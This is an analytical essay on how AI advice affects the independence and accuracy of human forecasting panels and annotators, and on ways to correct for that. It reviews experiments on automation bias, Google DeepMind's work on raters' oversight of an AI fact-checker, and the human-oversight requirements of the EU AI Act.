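In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant makes a crowd's forecasts worse. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, the dollar's value in roubles and the number of commercial flights in operation. Everyone had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot, but beyond that could use it as much as they liked.

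The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots. The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters. The noisy assistant was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group used an older, much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

When asked directly, the good assistant gave forecasts that were off by 4% to 55%, while the noisy assistant's were off by 13% to 471%. The noisy assistant was less accurate on every question.

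The table shows the errors of individuals and of the crowd, in standard deviations of the control group's errors. The last two columns leave out a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, or "hash rate".

| Chatbot | Individuals, all six | Crowd, all six | Individuals, without Bitcoin | Crowd, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (control) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
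| Noisy assistant | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, individual error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the noisy assistant, which was designed to give bad advice. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. Surprisingly, the crowd's error was lowest with the noisy assistant.

The Bitcoin question, which asked about the hash rate, explains most of this result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, a much smaller number. People with the noisy assistant were much less likely to do so, and their median forecast was 100,000 times higher than the other groups'. The crowd figures in the table imply an error on this question of about 2.6 for the control group and the good assistant's group, and about 1.1 for the noisy assistant's group. This question accounted for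 more than three-quarters of the control group's total error across all six questions.

Without that question, the noisy assistant made individuals 29% more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error, from 0.15 to 0.28. The condition for harm predicts this result for a mediocre source. The result also resembles that of Fügener and colleagues' simulated groups, though here people gave quantities instead of labels. The good assistant made both individuals and the crowd more accurate.

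That reading has several weaknesses. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave out the Bitcoin question after seeing the data. The 95% intervals around the crowd figures are narrow (0.27 to 0.31 for the noisy assistant), but they greatly understate the uncertainty about other questions, since removing one question reversed the order of the groups. The researchers themselves concluded only that the assistants did not consistently harm the crowd.

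It is also unclear whether the crowd figures measure the error of the crowd's median forecast. The paper introduces them as a test of median forecasts, but then describes taking the median of the outcome variable, which was each person's error. If the figures are medians of individual errors, 0.28 is the error of a typical person with the noisy assistant. A crowd's median forecast can be much more accurate than that, because forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low.

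The test of homogenization was indirect because it measured the accuracy of median forecasts, not the spread of forecasts. On all six questions, individual errors varied less with either GPT-4-Turbo assistant than in the control group, by between 2% and 90%. Forecasts on opposite sides of the truth can have equal errors, but such a consistent fall suggests that the forecasts became more alike, or at least that fewer people made wild guesses.

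The assistants may have helped mainly by preventing wild guesses. Someone who has no idea how many commercial flights operate worldwide learns a lot from a chatbot's estimate, even if it is 46% too high. That would explain why bad advice helped individuals nearly as much as good advice. A panel estimating the probability of a vaccine approval has less to gain from this kind of help, because its answers can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

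Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so that all three groups would engage equally with the task. This is reasonable, but it means the gains are relative to people using a weak chatbot, not to unaided people.

The assistants also used an old model, GPT-4-Turbo, which had no internet access and whose training data ended in April 2023. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that systems that retrieve evidence have approached human accuracy on selected sets of questions. A current assistant would probably resemble the good assistant more than the noisy one, and so be less likely to reduce the crowd's accuracy.

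In a later experiment, *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) compared forecasts by nearly 300 managers and executives, some of whom consulted ChatGPT while others consulted their peers. Those who used ChatGPT made worse predictions. Because the experiment compares two sources of advice, it bears more on whether panel members should consult a model or each other than on whether a model's estimate makes a crowd's answers too alike.

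### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, across three pairs of models on 568 Metaculus questions. This correlation matters when people choose their own chatbots. Because Spiro measured errors against outcomes, the figure also reflects the chance in each outcome.

An extreme case shows how much that can matter. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers near 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half the questions resolve yes. Whenever one does, both forecasters are about 50 points too low, and whenever one resolves no, both are about 50 points too high. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, which the two errors share, and each forecaster's choices add a variance of only 0.01, so

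correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

Their forecasts are completely unrelated, yet their errors have the same correlation that Byun and Wilder reported for people and models on ForecastBench questions.

Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction. Let V be the variance of a model's error measured against the fully informed probability, and L the variance that chance adds to the outcomes. If the models can't foresee how chance will turn out,

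measured correlation = (true correlation × V + L) / (V + L)

The models' Brier scores and average biases imply that V + L is about 0.16. L is the Brier score that even a perfect forecaster would get because of chance, so it should be no more than the Metaculus community's score of 0.084. The true correlation would be about 0.52 if L is 0.084, and about 0.77 if L is close to zero.

The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, which would violate the assumption about chance. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely cases. Excluding them barely changed the measured correlation, but the lower figure of 0.52 is still approximate.

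Spiro's practical conclusion still holds after the correction. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, three equally accurate models provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and as much as 1.5 if it is 0.52. Checking a forecast with a second and third chatbot therefore provides much less reassurance than checking it with two independent sources would.

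The comparison with people is harder to defend. Spiro compares the models' error correlation of 0.77 with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and concludes that models' errors are three to five times as correlated. But chance would also inflate the correlation between two people's errors on these questions. A fair comparison would use individual human forecasts of the same questions and measure their errors the same way.

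### Whether Metaculus moved towards the models

Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 1 with the first after February 1, 2023, and checked whether the community forecast had moved towards the forecasts that three later models gave for the same question.

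The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models'. The correlation between the community's movement and the direction of the models' forecasts was 0.20 (p = 0.007). But news that emerged over those months would have moved the community towards the eventual outcome, and the models' forecasts also tended to lie in that direction. Spiro therefore used a regression to separate movement towards the models from movement towards the outcome. The remaining movement towards the models was 0.023, which was not significant (p = 0.36).

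That number works like a weight on advice for the whole community, whose forecasts moved about 2% of the way toward the models' forecasts beyond what the outcomes explained. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect this small. It is more informative about large effects, because the 95% interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. If forecasters who consulted a chatbot gave it a weight of 0.3, as in many advice-taking experiments, the upper limit would suggest that fewer than a quarter of forecasters consulted one.

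Even that is uncertain, because the models in the test were not the ones people could use in early 2023, so the regression may understate how much the advice they actually received influenced them. Metaculus also reports a median that favours recent forecasts, and a median moves little when a minority of people copy a chatbot. Most importantly, the result is weak evidence about 2026 because the window closed about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters are likely to have been using it regularly.

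Spiro found no change in the variance of community forecasts either, but that variance is measured across different questions, so it doesn't show whether forecasters' answers to the same question became more alike.

Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect of the estimated size. If precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, as it usually does, 500 would raise the chance of detection to only about 46%. Reaching the conventional 80% would take roughly 1,300 questions.

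### From optional chat to a shared default

In all of these studies, forecasters used AI through chat and decided what to ask. On Metaculus, they also decided whether to consult a model at all. The closest evidence on crowds that are given a number before they forecast comes from Estimize users who saw the consensus first, and from Becker and colleagues' centralized groups, but in both cases the shared number came from people.

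A chatbot can harm a crowd's accuracy less than a default probability does, because it doesn't give everyone the same number. Schoenegger and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo with some randomness, so two people who typed the same question could receive different forecasts. People also phrase questions differently and supply different facts. Some of the model's error therefore varies between conversations and partly cancels in the crowd average.

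In the earlier 25-member panel, the unaided average had an error of 0.064, which rose to 0.082 when everyone gave the same model estimate a weight of 0.81. If each member instead asked the model separately, and half the variance of the model's error were independent between conversations, the crowd's error at the same weight would be 0.060, slightly lower than with no model.

A ministry could get the same benefit from a default by asking the model 25 times, with varied wording, and showing everyone the average. This would remove only the error that changes between runs. A mistake about how the regulator works would probably appear in every run.

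Chat could also do more harm than a default estimate. A model's arguments may persuade people who would have ignored its number alone, and a crowd member who raises a doubt in the chat may end up convinced that the doubt was unimportant. None of these experiments compares chatting with a model to seeing its estimate on a form.

Da and Huang's experiment would be a good template for testing defaults. A forecasting platform could show a model's estimate to randomly chosen users, hide it from the rest, and compare the two groups on the spread of their forecasts and the accuracy of their averages. Quantities such as earnings suit this test better than yes-or-no events, which could need thousands of questions for luck to average out.

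## Recovering independent information after people have seen the estimate

If a ministry has already shown its whole panel the model's 60% estimate, it can't make the members forget it. But if it knows how far they moved, or recorded what they thought beforehand, it may be able to work out what their average would have been without it and reduce the model's influence.

### Working back from the revised average

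Suppose every member gives the default the same weight, w. The revised average is then (1 − w) × unaided average + w × default, which rearranges to

unaided average = (revised average − w × default) / (1 − w)

If a group's revised average is 50% and its members moved halfway from their own estimates to the AI's estimate of 60%, their unaided average was (50 − 0.5 × 60) / (1 − 0.5) = 40%. This works even if the revised answers are bunched tightly around the AI's estimate. It fails completely only when members give the AI's estimate a weight of 1, because everyone has then copied it and the formula divides zero by zero.

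The ministry has to know the weight, though, and a small mistake about it causes a larger error the further people have moved toward the estimate. The table shows what a ministry would infer from a revised average of 54.3%.

| Weight the ministry assumes | Unaided average it infers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48.6% |
| 0.75 | 37.2% |
| 0.81 | 30.0% |
| 0.85 | 22.0% |
| 0.90 | 3.0% |

With a weight of 0.91 on the AI's estimate, the inferred unaided average is negative. The organizer can't estimate the weight from a panel that sees the default first unless the default is randomized, and even then 25 people are too few to estimate it well. Borrowing a weight from published research is no safer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, two ways of averaging gave weights of 0.65 and 0.38 on the city's AI. For a panel with a revised average of 50%, those weights would imply unaided averages of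 31% and 44%. When participants in that study saw two recommendations at once, they gave their own forecast only about a third of the weight, and the formula would then need a separate weight for each source.

Members also use different weights. This causes no error on average if the weights are unrelated to what members would have said unaided, but they may well be related. Suppose half the panel would say 20% and moves 0.4 of the way to the model's 60%, while the other half would say 50% and moves 0.8 of the way. Their answers are 36% and 58%, with an average of 47%. Putting the average weight of 0.6 into the formula gives an unaided average of 27.5%, but the true average is 35%. The correct weight is 0.48, the total distance members moved divided by the total distance they could have moved. Calculating it requires the members' unaided estimates, which the formula was meant to replace.

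Some people submit the AI's estimate unchanged, and others keep their own answer whatever the advice. If 20 members submit the default and five ignore it, the average weight on the default is 0.8 and the formula gives the average of those five people's answers. If individual errors are about 20 points, an average of five people is typically 9 points off, compared with 4 for all 25, and the five may not be typical of the panel. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), people changed their first answer after AI advice in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the task. An individual's answer of 50% might therefore come from someone who always thought 50%, or from someone who thought 40% and moved halfway to an AI estimate of 60%.

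Rounding adds a further error. Forecasters tend to round to multiples of five. If everyone on a panel would have answered 54.3% but writes 55%, the inferred average rises from 30% to almost 34%. Rounding errors mostly cancel when answers are well spread out, but a strong default keeps the answers close together, so the errors cancel less.

### Asking people what others will say

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed pivoting, a correction for any crowd whose members rely on shared information. It doesn't need a weight or a first estimate. Each person gives their own estimate and guesses the average estimate of everyone else. The gap between the two shows whether people's private information supports a higher or lower estimate than the shared information does.

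Suppose the news everyone has read suggests a 60% chance of approval. Each member of the vaccine panel also has some private evidence, and all the members' private evidence together would point to 30%. If members give their private evidence half the weight, they answer 45% on average. A typical member thinks the truth is about 45%, so they expect the others' private evidence to point to about 45% too. They also expect the others to move only halfway from the news to that evidence, so they predict that the others will answer 52.5% on average.

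The simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the panel's average away from the guesses by the size of the gap:

minimal pivot = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess)

Here that is 45 − 7.5 = 37.5%, which is closer to 30% but still too high. In a large crowd the ideal correction multiplies the gap by

1 / (share of people with private information × weight they give it)

Everyone on this panel has private information and gives it half the weight, so the multiplier is 2 and the corrected forecast is 45 − 15 = 30%. A real organizer doesn't know what share of the panel has private information or how much weight they give it. The minimal pivot uses a multiplier of 1, the smallest the theory allows, so it tends to correct too little.

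Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for always using a multiplier of 2. If people behave as the theory assumes, this is the largest multiplier that can't make a large crowd's expected squared error worse than a simple average's. Rilling compared the methods on 12 existing datasets. The table shows how much each pivot reduced the typical error compared with the simple average.

| Task | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
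|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Biased coins (3 datasets) | 8% to 29% | 8% to 30% |
| Trivia (5 datasets) | 4% to 14% | 8% to 25% |
| College basketball (2 datasets) | 1% to 2% | 1% to 3% |

The basketball games are the only future events here, and pivoting hardly helped with them, partly because luck in the results counts as error for every method. Even so, a ministry that forecasts events should expect pivoting to help less than it did in the coin experiments, which match the theory closely because the researchers controlled exactly which flips each person saw.

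Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that landed heads about half the time, and less with very biased ones. People's estimates and guesses both leaned towards 50%, probably because they expected coins to be fair. Pivoting may therefore improve forecasts for a vaccine with a middling chance of approval more than forecasts for a rare disaster.

A later method, from *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, uses the same two questions to weight each person's estimate individually. It had lower error than the minimal pivot in 11 of Rilling's 12 datasets.

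Everyone on a default-first panel has seen the model's estimate, so it is shared information too, and an organizer could use this kind of pivoting afterward. But members would have to judge how much the others relied on the default, and someone who anchors on 60% may also guess that everyone else will say about 60%. A member who copies the default and expects the others to do the same adds nothing to the gap between members' own estimates and their predictions of others' estimates.

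Pivoting also recovers little of the information that only one person has. If the member who heard from the inspector says 20% and the other 24 say 60%, the panel's average is 58.4%. If everyone expects the others to say about 60%, the minimal pivot lowers that average only to 56.8% and the neutral pivot to 55.2%.

### Using the first estimates

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, the INSEAD working paper, adapts pivoting to people who revise their forecasts with an AI's help. It proposes moving the average of the revised forecasts towards or away from the average of the experts' first forecasts. This is meant to correct both for the AI's excessive weight in the average and for experts who give the AI's forecast more or less weight than is best for their own accuracy.

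For example, suppose the panel's first estimates average 30%. The members then see the model's 60% and give it a weight of 0.81, the best weight for each of them in the earlier arithmetic, so their revised average is 54.3%. The best weight for the crowd was 0.29. A forecast with that weight would be

0.71 × 30 + 0.29 × 60 = 38.7%

To get there from the revised average, the ministry moves about 64% of the way back to the first average. In general,

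share of the way back = 1 − (best weight for the crowd / weight members used)

If members had given the model a weight of only 0.15, their revised average would be 34.5% and the share would be negative. The ministry would then move away from the first average and again arrive at 38.7%.

All of this requires the first estimates. A revised average of 54.3% could also come from people who started at 48.6% and moved halfway to the default. That panel's corrected forecast would be 51.9%, but a ministry that records only the revised answers can't tell the two panels apart.

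In three laboratory experiments, the INSEAD procedure was at least as accurate as the AI-assisted crowd, the AI alone and the unassisted crowd, and in many cases more accurate. Even matching the best of the three is useful, because an organizer seldom knows beforehand which it will be. The ministry still needs a rough estimate of the best weight for the crowd. With the panel and model from the earlier arithmetic, any weight up to 0.58 gives a forecast at least as accurate as the unaided average.

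The ministry would also get 38.7% by keeping the panel and the model separate and combining their estimates by a rule. When everyone uses the same weight, the revised answers add no information to the first estimates and the default. Letting people revise then doesn't improve the forecast, though it does no harm as long as someone has kept the first estimates.

Revised estimates can add information when people move toward advice by different amounts for good reasons. Zhang's *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* uses those differences to find the better-informed members of a group. The method sorts first estimates into clusters, shows everyone the same advice (such as the group's average) and collects revised estimates. It then averages the revised estimates of the cluster that moved the smallest share of the way to the advice. Suppose the advice is a model's estimate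 of 60%. Some panelists start near 45% and move 0.8 of the way to it, while others start near 20% and move 0.3 of the way. The forecast would be the second cluster's average revised estimate, about 32%.

Zhang expects people with good information to move less after seeing advice because they have less to learn from it. The method consistently beat the alternatives, including those that ask people to guess what others will say, and one of Zhang's studies used advice from an AI. It can fail if well-informed people conform or badly informed people are stubborn, and it needs clusters that are far enough apart to distinguish. These limits make it riskier than the INSEAD pivot for a panel of 25, since a few confident but mistaken members who start close together could supply the whole forecast.

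### Procedures that record a first answer

Some established methods of consulting experts already collect the necessary data. In the Delphi method, a facilitator gathers anonymous answers, circulates a summary and asks for revised answers, often over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, compare and discuss their answers, then answer privately again. A ministry could use either procedure and show experts the model's estimate after the first round.

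The ministry should not show members the model's estimate at the same moment that they see one another's answers. Suppose the inspector's story comes out in the discussion and everyone lowers their estimate. If members had also just seen the model's 60%, the ministry couldn't tell how much of the change was due to the story and how much to the model. Pivoting back towards the first average would then discard some of what the panel had learned from the story. An extra round fixes this by having members answer alone, discuss and answer again before they see the model's estimate and revise. The second set of answers becomes the baseline for the pivot.

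Discussion can be worth keeping because it can make a crowd's average estimate more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), 5,180 people at a public event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They had 20 seconds to answer each question, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then revised their own estimates. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the first estimates. The groups were separate, so a mistake that one group accepted didn't spread to the others.

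The forecasting platform Metaculus hides the community forecast for a period after a question opens. This discourages copying, which would otherwise be a good strategy because the community forecast is usually accurate. It also produces a set of forecasts from people who hadn't seen the community's number. To use them for pivoting, a platform has to save their average when it reveals the number, because the running average soon mixes them with later forecasts. The average described in Metaculus' *FAQ* also gives more weight to recent forecasts. People who join after the reveal have no forecast from the hidden period. Some early forecasters don't come back, so an unchanged forecast may mean that someone saw the number and disagreed, or that they never looked.

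Forecasters can still see an AI's forecast when a platform hides the community forecast. To correct for AI advice, a platform would have to hide both, reveal them at different times and save the forecasts people make in between.

Own-first procedures have drawbacks. Each person answers twice and can't save time by starting from a default. People who know they can revise may put little thought into a first answer, and others become attached to theirs, like the radiologists who rarely changed their provisional answers. An organizer can reduce the work by asking only some members for a first estimate, because the INSEAD pivot needs only the average. If the ministry picks eight of the 25 at random, individual errors will typically put their average about 7 points off, compared with 4 points for the whole panel. But the other 17 might then think less for themselves, and a formula can only give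 more weight to views that people have formed. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

### When the first estimate already includes a model's

Members who work at home can ask a chatbot before they record the estimate that is supposed to be their own. The next table continues the example, in which the unaided average is 30% and the revised average is 54.3%. It assumes that the chatbot also gives 60%, that people who consult it give its estimate a weight of 0.81, and that seeing the same number again on the ministry's form doesn't change their estimates further.

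| Members who asked a chatbot first | First average | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 38.7% |
| Half | 42.2% | 47.3% |
| All | 54.3% | 56.0% |

If half the panel has asked the model, the correction still helps but falls almost 9 points short. If everyone has, the correction makes the forecast worse by moving it closer to the model's 60%. The ministry is counting the model twice, although it believes it is combining the model with 25 independent people.

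An organizer would find it hard to tell whether people had consulted a chatbot before giving their first estimates. Estimates close to the answers popular chatbots give might be a sign, but people who have read the news that chatbots draw on will also give similar estimates. The organizer could collect first estimates in a room without phones or laptops. That works for questions like the height of the Eiffel Tower, but forecasters need to look things up, and many of them now use AI to do it. Taking away their devices would make their estimates more independent but probably less accurate.

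The ministry also can't enforce a ban in members' homes, and a ban gives them a reason to hide that they used a model. It seems better to let members use a model and ask them to note any probability it gave them, and whether they saw it before or after writing down their own. The ministry could then take its first average from the members who had seen no model probability. They may differ from the rest of the panel, as Estimize users who skipped the consensus page may have differed from those who read it, and there may be few of them by late 2026.

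## Oversight that depends on independent human views

So far, the ministry has wanted its panel's answers only to make a forecast more accurate. It may also want them as a check on the model, and these purposes can conflict. If members adopt a good model's estimate, the forecast probably improves, but their agreement gives the ministry no new reason to trust the model.

### A better estimate can be a worse check

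Suppose the ministry asks how likely a newly approved vaccine is to cause a side effect serious enough to force its withdrawal. A model estimates the risk at 2%. The panel, working without the model, would estimate it at 18%. The ministry's rules require specialists to review the model's sources and reasoning when the gap is at least 10 points, so this 16-point gap triggers a review.

If members instead start from the model's number and give it a weight of 0.81, their average is

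0.19 × 18 + 0.81 × 2 = 5%

That is only 3 points above the model's estimate, so no review follows.

The 0.81 is an assumption. In the earlier arithmetic it was the weight that made each member most accurate, and people in most experiments give advice less weight than that. But the review disappears at lower weights too, because

gap after seeing the model's number = (1 − w) × gap without it

A 16-point gap shrinks to less than 10 points once the weight on the AI's estimate passes 0.375. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave AI advice weights of 0.55 and 0.65, which would leave gaps of about 7 and 6 points. At a weight of 0.81, the panel would trigger a review only if its estimate of the risk without the model would have been about 55% or higher.

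The panel's 5% may still be the better forecast. If a full investigation would find a 4% risk, then 5% is excellent and 18% would have been a false alarm. If it would find a 15% risk, the ministry has lost both accuracy and a warning. The ministry can't tell from the 5% which case it is in. Estimates improve if their errors shrink on average across all questions, both those where the model is right and the few where it is badly wrong. A check is useful only on those few, and it fails if people adopt the model's mistake there.

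Lowering the threshold would work only if the ministry knew precisely how much weight members give the AI's number, as it must when it works back from a revised average. If the weight could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90, a revised gap of 1.9 points could mean an unaided gap of anywhere from 7.6 to 19 points. It is simpler to record members' own answers first, use those to trigger the review, and use the revised answers for the forecast if they are better. The hybrid confirmation tree also uses unaided answers this way, calling in a second person when the first person's answer disagrees with the AI's.

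### Several reviewers who saw the same default

An organization that doubts one reviewer will often add more. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the model's serious mistakes. If three reviewers miss mistakes independently, all three miss a given mistake only 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that a fifth of the model's mistakes look so reasonable that everyone who sees the model's answer before forming their own view accepts them, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30% of all the mistakes. But all three miss about 20% of them, and adding a hundred more reviewers would hardly change that.

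*JABER* (2026) describes how overlooking shared bias affects quality control for data labelling. Standard methods treat each person's or model's judgment as separate evidence, so when several annotators agree because of a shared bias, the system places too much confidence in their answer. It may then accept a wrong label, and it stops requesting further inspections.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much agreement a shared default can create. They recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community conversations. The main set of quotes came from New Yorkers talking about COVID vaccines and had 20 possible labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels for each quote, and a control group saw none. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also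 chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The 38% came from a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted, much like a prefilled probability. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that labels are reliable. Anyone who saw only the final labels here would have found far more agreement than these annotators reached by themselves.

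The annotators don't seem to have been careless. They failed simple comprehension questions no more often than the control group, and they took longer over each quote, partly because the form asked them to rate the suggestions. They also reported more confidence. Some suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. The themes are open to interpretation and there were no independent right answers, so the experiment is strong evidence of convergence but doesn't show whether the labels got worse.

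### When reviewed answers become the standard

Convergence is clearly harmful if an organization uses the reviewed labels to test the model that suggested them, because the test partly compares the model with itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the labels that apply and adds fewer that don't. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Each model's labels were the same in both tests.

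The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in 4 of the 200 quotes. Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels found it in 19, which moved it from the rarest of the three personal motivations to a tie for second. A health department could plan a different campaign as a result.

A test can favour the model even when reviewers answer first, if the answer key contains the model's mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI classifier whose prediction they saw after entering their own answer. The X-rays and the classifier's training labels came from the same public collection. Scored against that collection's labels,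 the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with the classifier.

One radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels. They considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. Of the 25 that the collection labelled healthy, they judged 14 ambiguous and five arthritic. On the 27 clear images, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. Under the collection's labels, a student could lose a mark for noticing arthritis that the classifier had missed and gain one for switching to the classifier's answer.

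The original benefit may still be real. The second test used about half as many images, so it was more likely to miss a real improvement, and the estimated effects were similar (odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16). The three doctors also agreed only modestly before they discussed the difficult cases. But the apparent direction of the students' over-reliance depended on how the researchers treated the ambiguous images, so any claim that reviewers trust a model the right amount depends on the accuracy of the answer key.

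An organization can measure the effect of suggestions by withholding them for a sample of cases. According to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), people who label objects in photographs accept a proposed category too readily. For comparison, annotators labelled 1,000 random objects from each dataset without a proposed category, which took significantly longer. The paper describes two corrections that lower the proposed category's inflated share of votes. Such a correction can fix an average but can't identify which objects an unprompted annotator would have labelled differently.

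### Showing the verdict or only the evidence

Developers train and test AI systems partly with human ratings of their output. As the output gets harder to judge, some developers want to give raters an AI assistant, an approach Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight". Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving them.

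In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared human raters with an AI fact-checker they had built. Both judged whether sentences from the Gemini model's answers were factually accurate. The AI searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences with known answers, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The AI checked each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

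Separate groups of raters then judged the low-confidence sentences, with each group shown different parts of the AI's work. Raters who saw its search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, did better than unaided raters. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance, so the evidence did no detectable harm. A search can turn up a useful source even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

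Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, the best result of any group. But they did significantly worse than people with no help when the AI was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also made raters more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. A verdict alone had no statistically significant effect of this kind, so people seem to have been misled by verdicts that appeared to have some support. Another group saw two versions of the AI's output that argued for opposite verdicts, and did no better or worse than unaided raters. They may have ignored the arguments, which were very long.

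These effects changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped raters on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than having no help. An organization that tests its review screen only once, on new staff, could easily keep using it after it has started to make reviewers less accurate.

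The most accurate arrangement left confident verdicts to the AI and gave the remaining sentences to raters who saw the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, although some of those raters had practised in earlier rounds and the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences. This arrangement is a good way to improve ratings but a weak check on the AI. The reported percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes. About 125 of them, more than half, were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%, which no person would have seen. The AI was seldom wrong on those sentences, but there were so many of them that they still accounted for most of its mistakes.

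A model's confidence can also draw people's attention away from its mistakes, even when they see every case. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in images. Those who were shown the model's uncertainty for each box worked faster and produced better annotations, but they edited fewer of the low-uncertainty boxes. That is a sensible use of time if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, but if they aren't, mistakes in low-uncertainty boxes are the most likely to get through.

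### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A model that forecasts vaccine approvals would probably not count as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including the ability to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

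Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a review in which clinicians gave up a correct judgment for a computer's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

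Under the law, a high-risk system must be supplied in a form that lets overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Awareness may not be enough. Jain and colleagues' raters read several warnings that the assistant could be misleading and that its verdict was only a prediction, yet many still made mistakes by following it.

Compliance is also hard to test, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. To show that an official over-relied on a system, a regulator would need to know what the official would have decided without it, and usually the right answer too. Most organizations record neither, but they could estimate how officials would decide without the system by withholding its output in a random sample of cases, where that is safe.

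For remote biometric identification, Article 14 goes further and prohibits acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is the closest the article comes to requiring independent human views. But both people are verifying the match that the system proposed, so they start from the same default. If the system has confused two people who look alike, both reviewers may well make the same mistake. The article doesn't require showing each reviewer several candidates without marking the system's choice, which would come closer to two separate checks.

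The two-person rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because those areas are likely to be among the main uses of such systems.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

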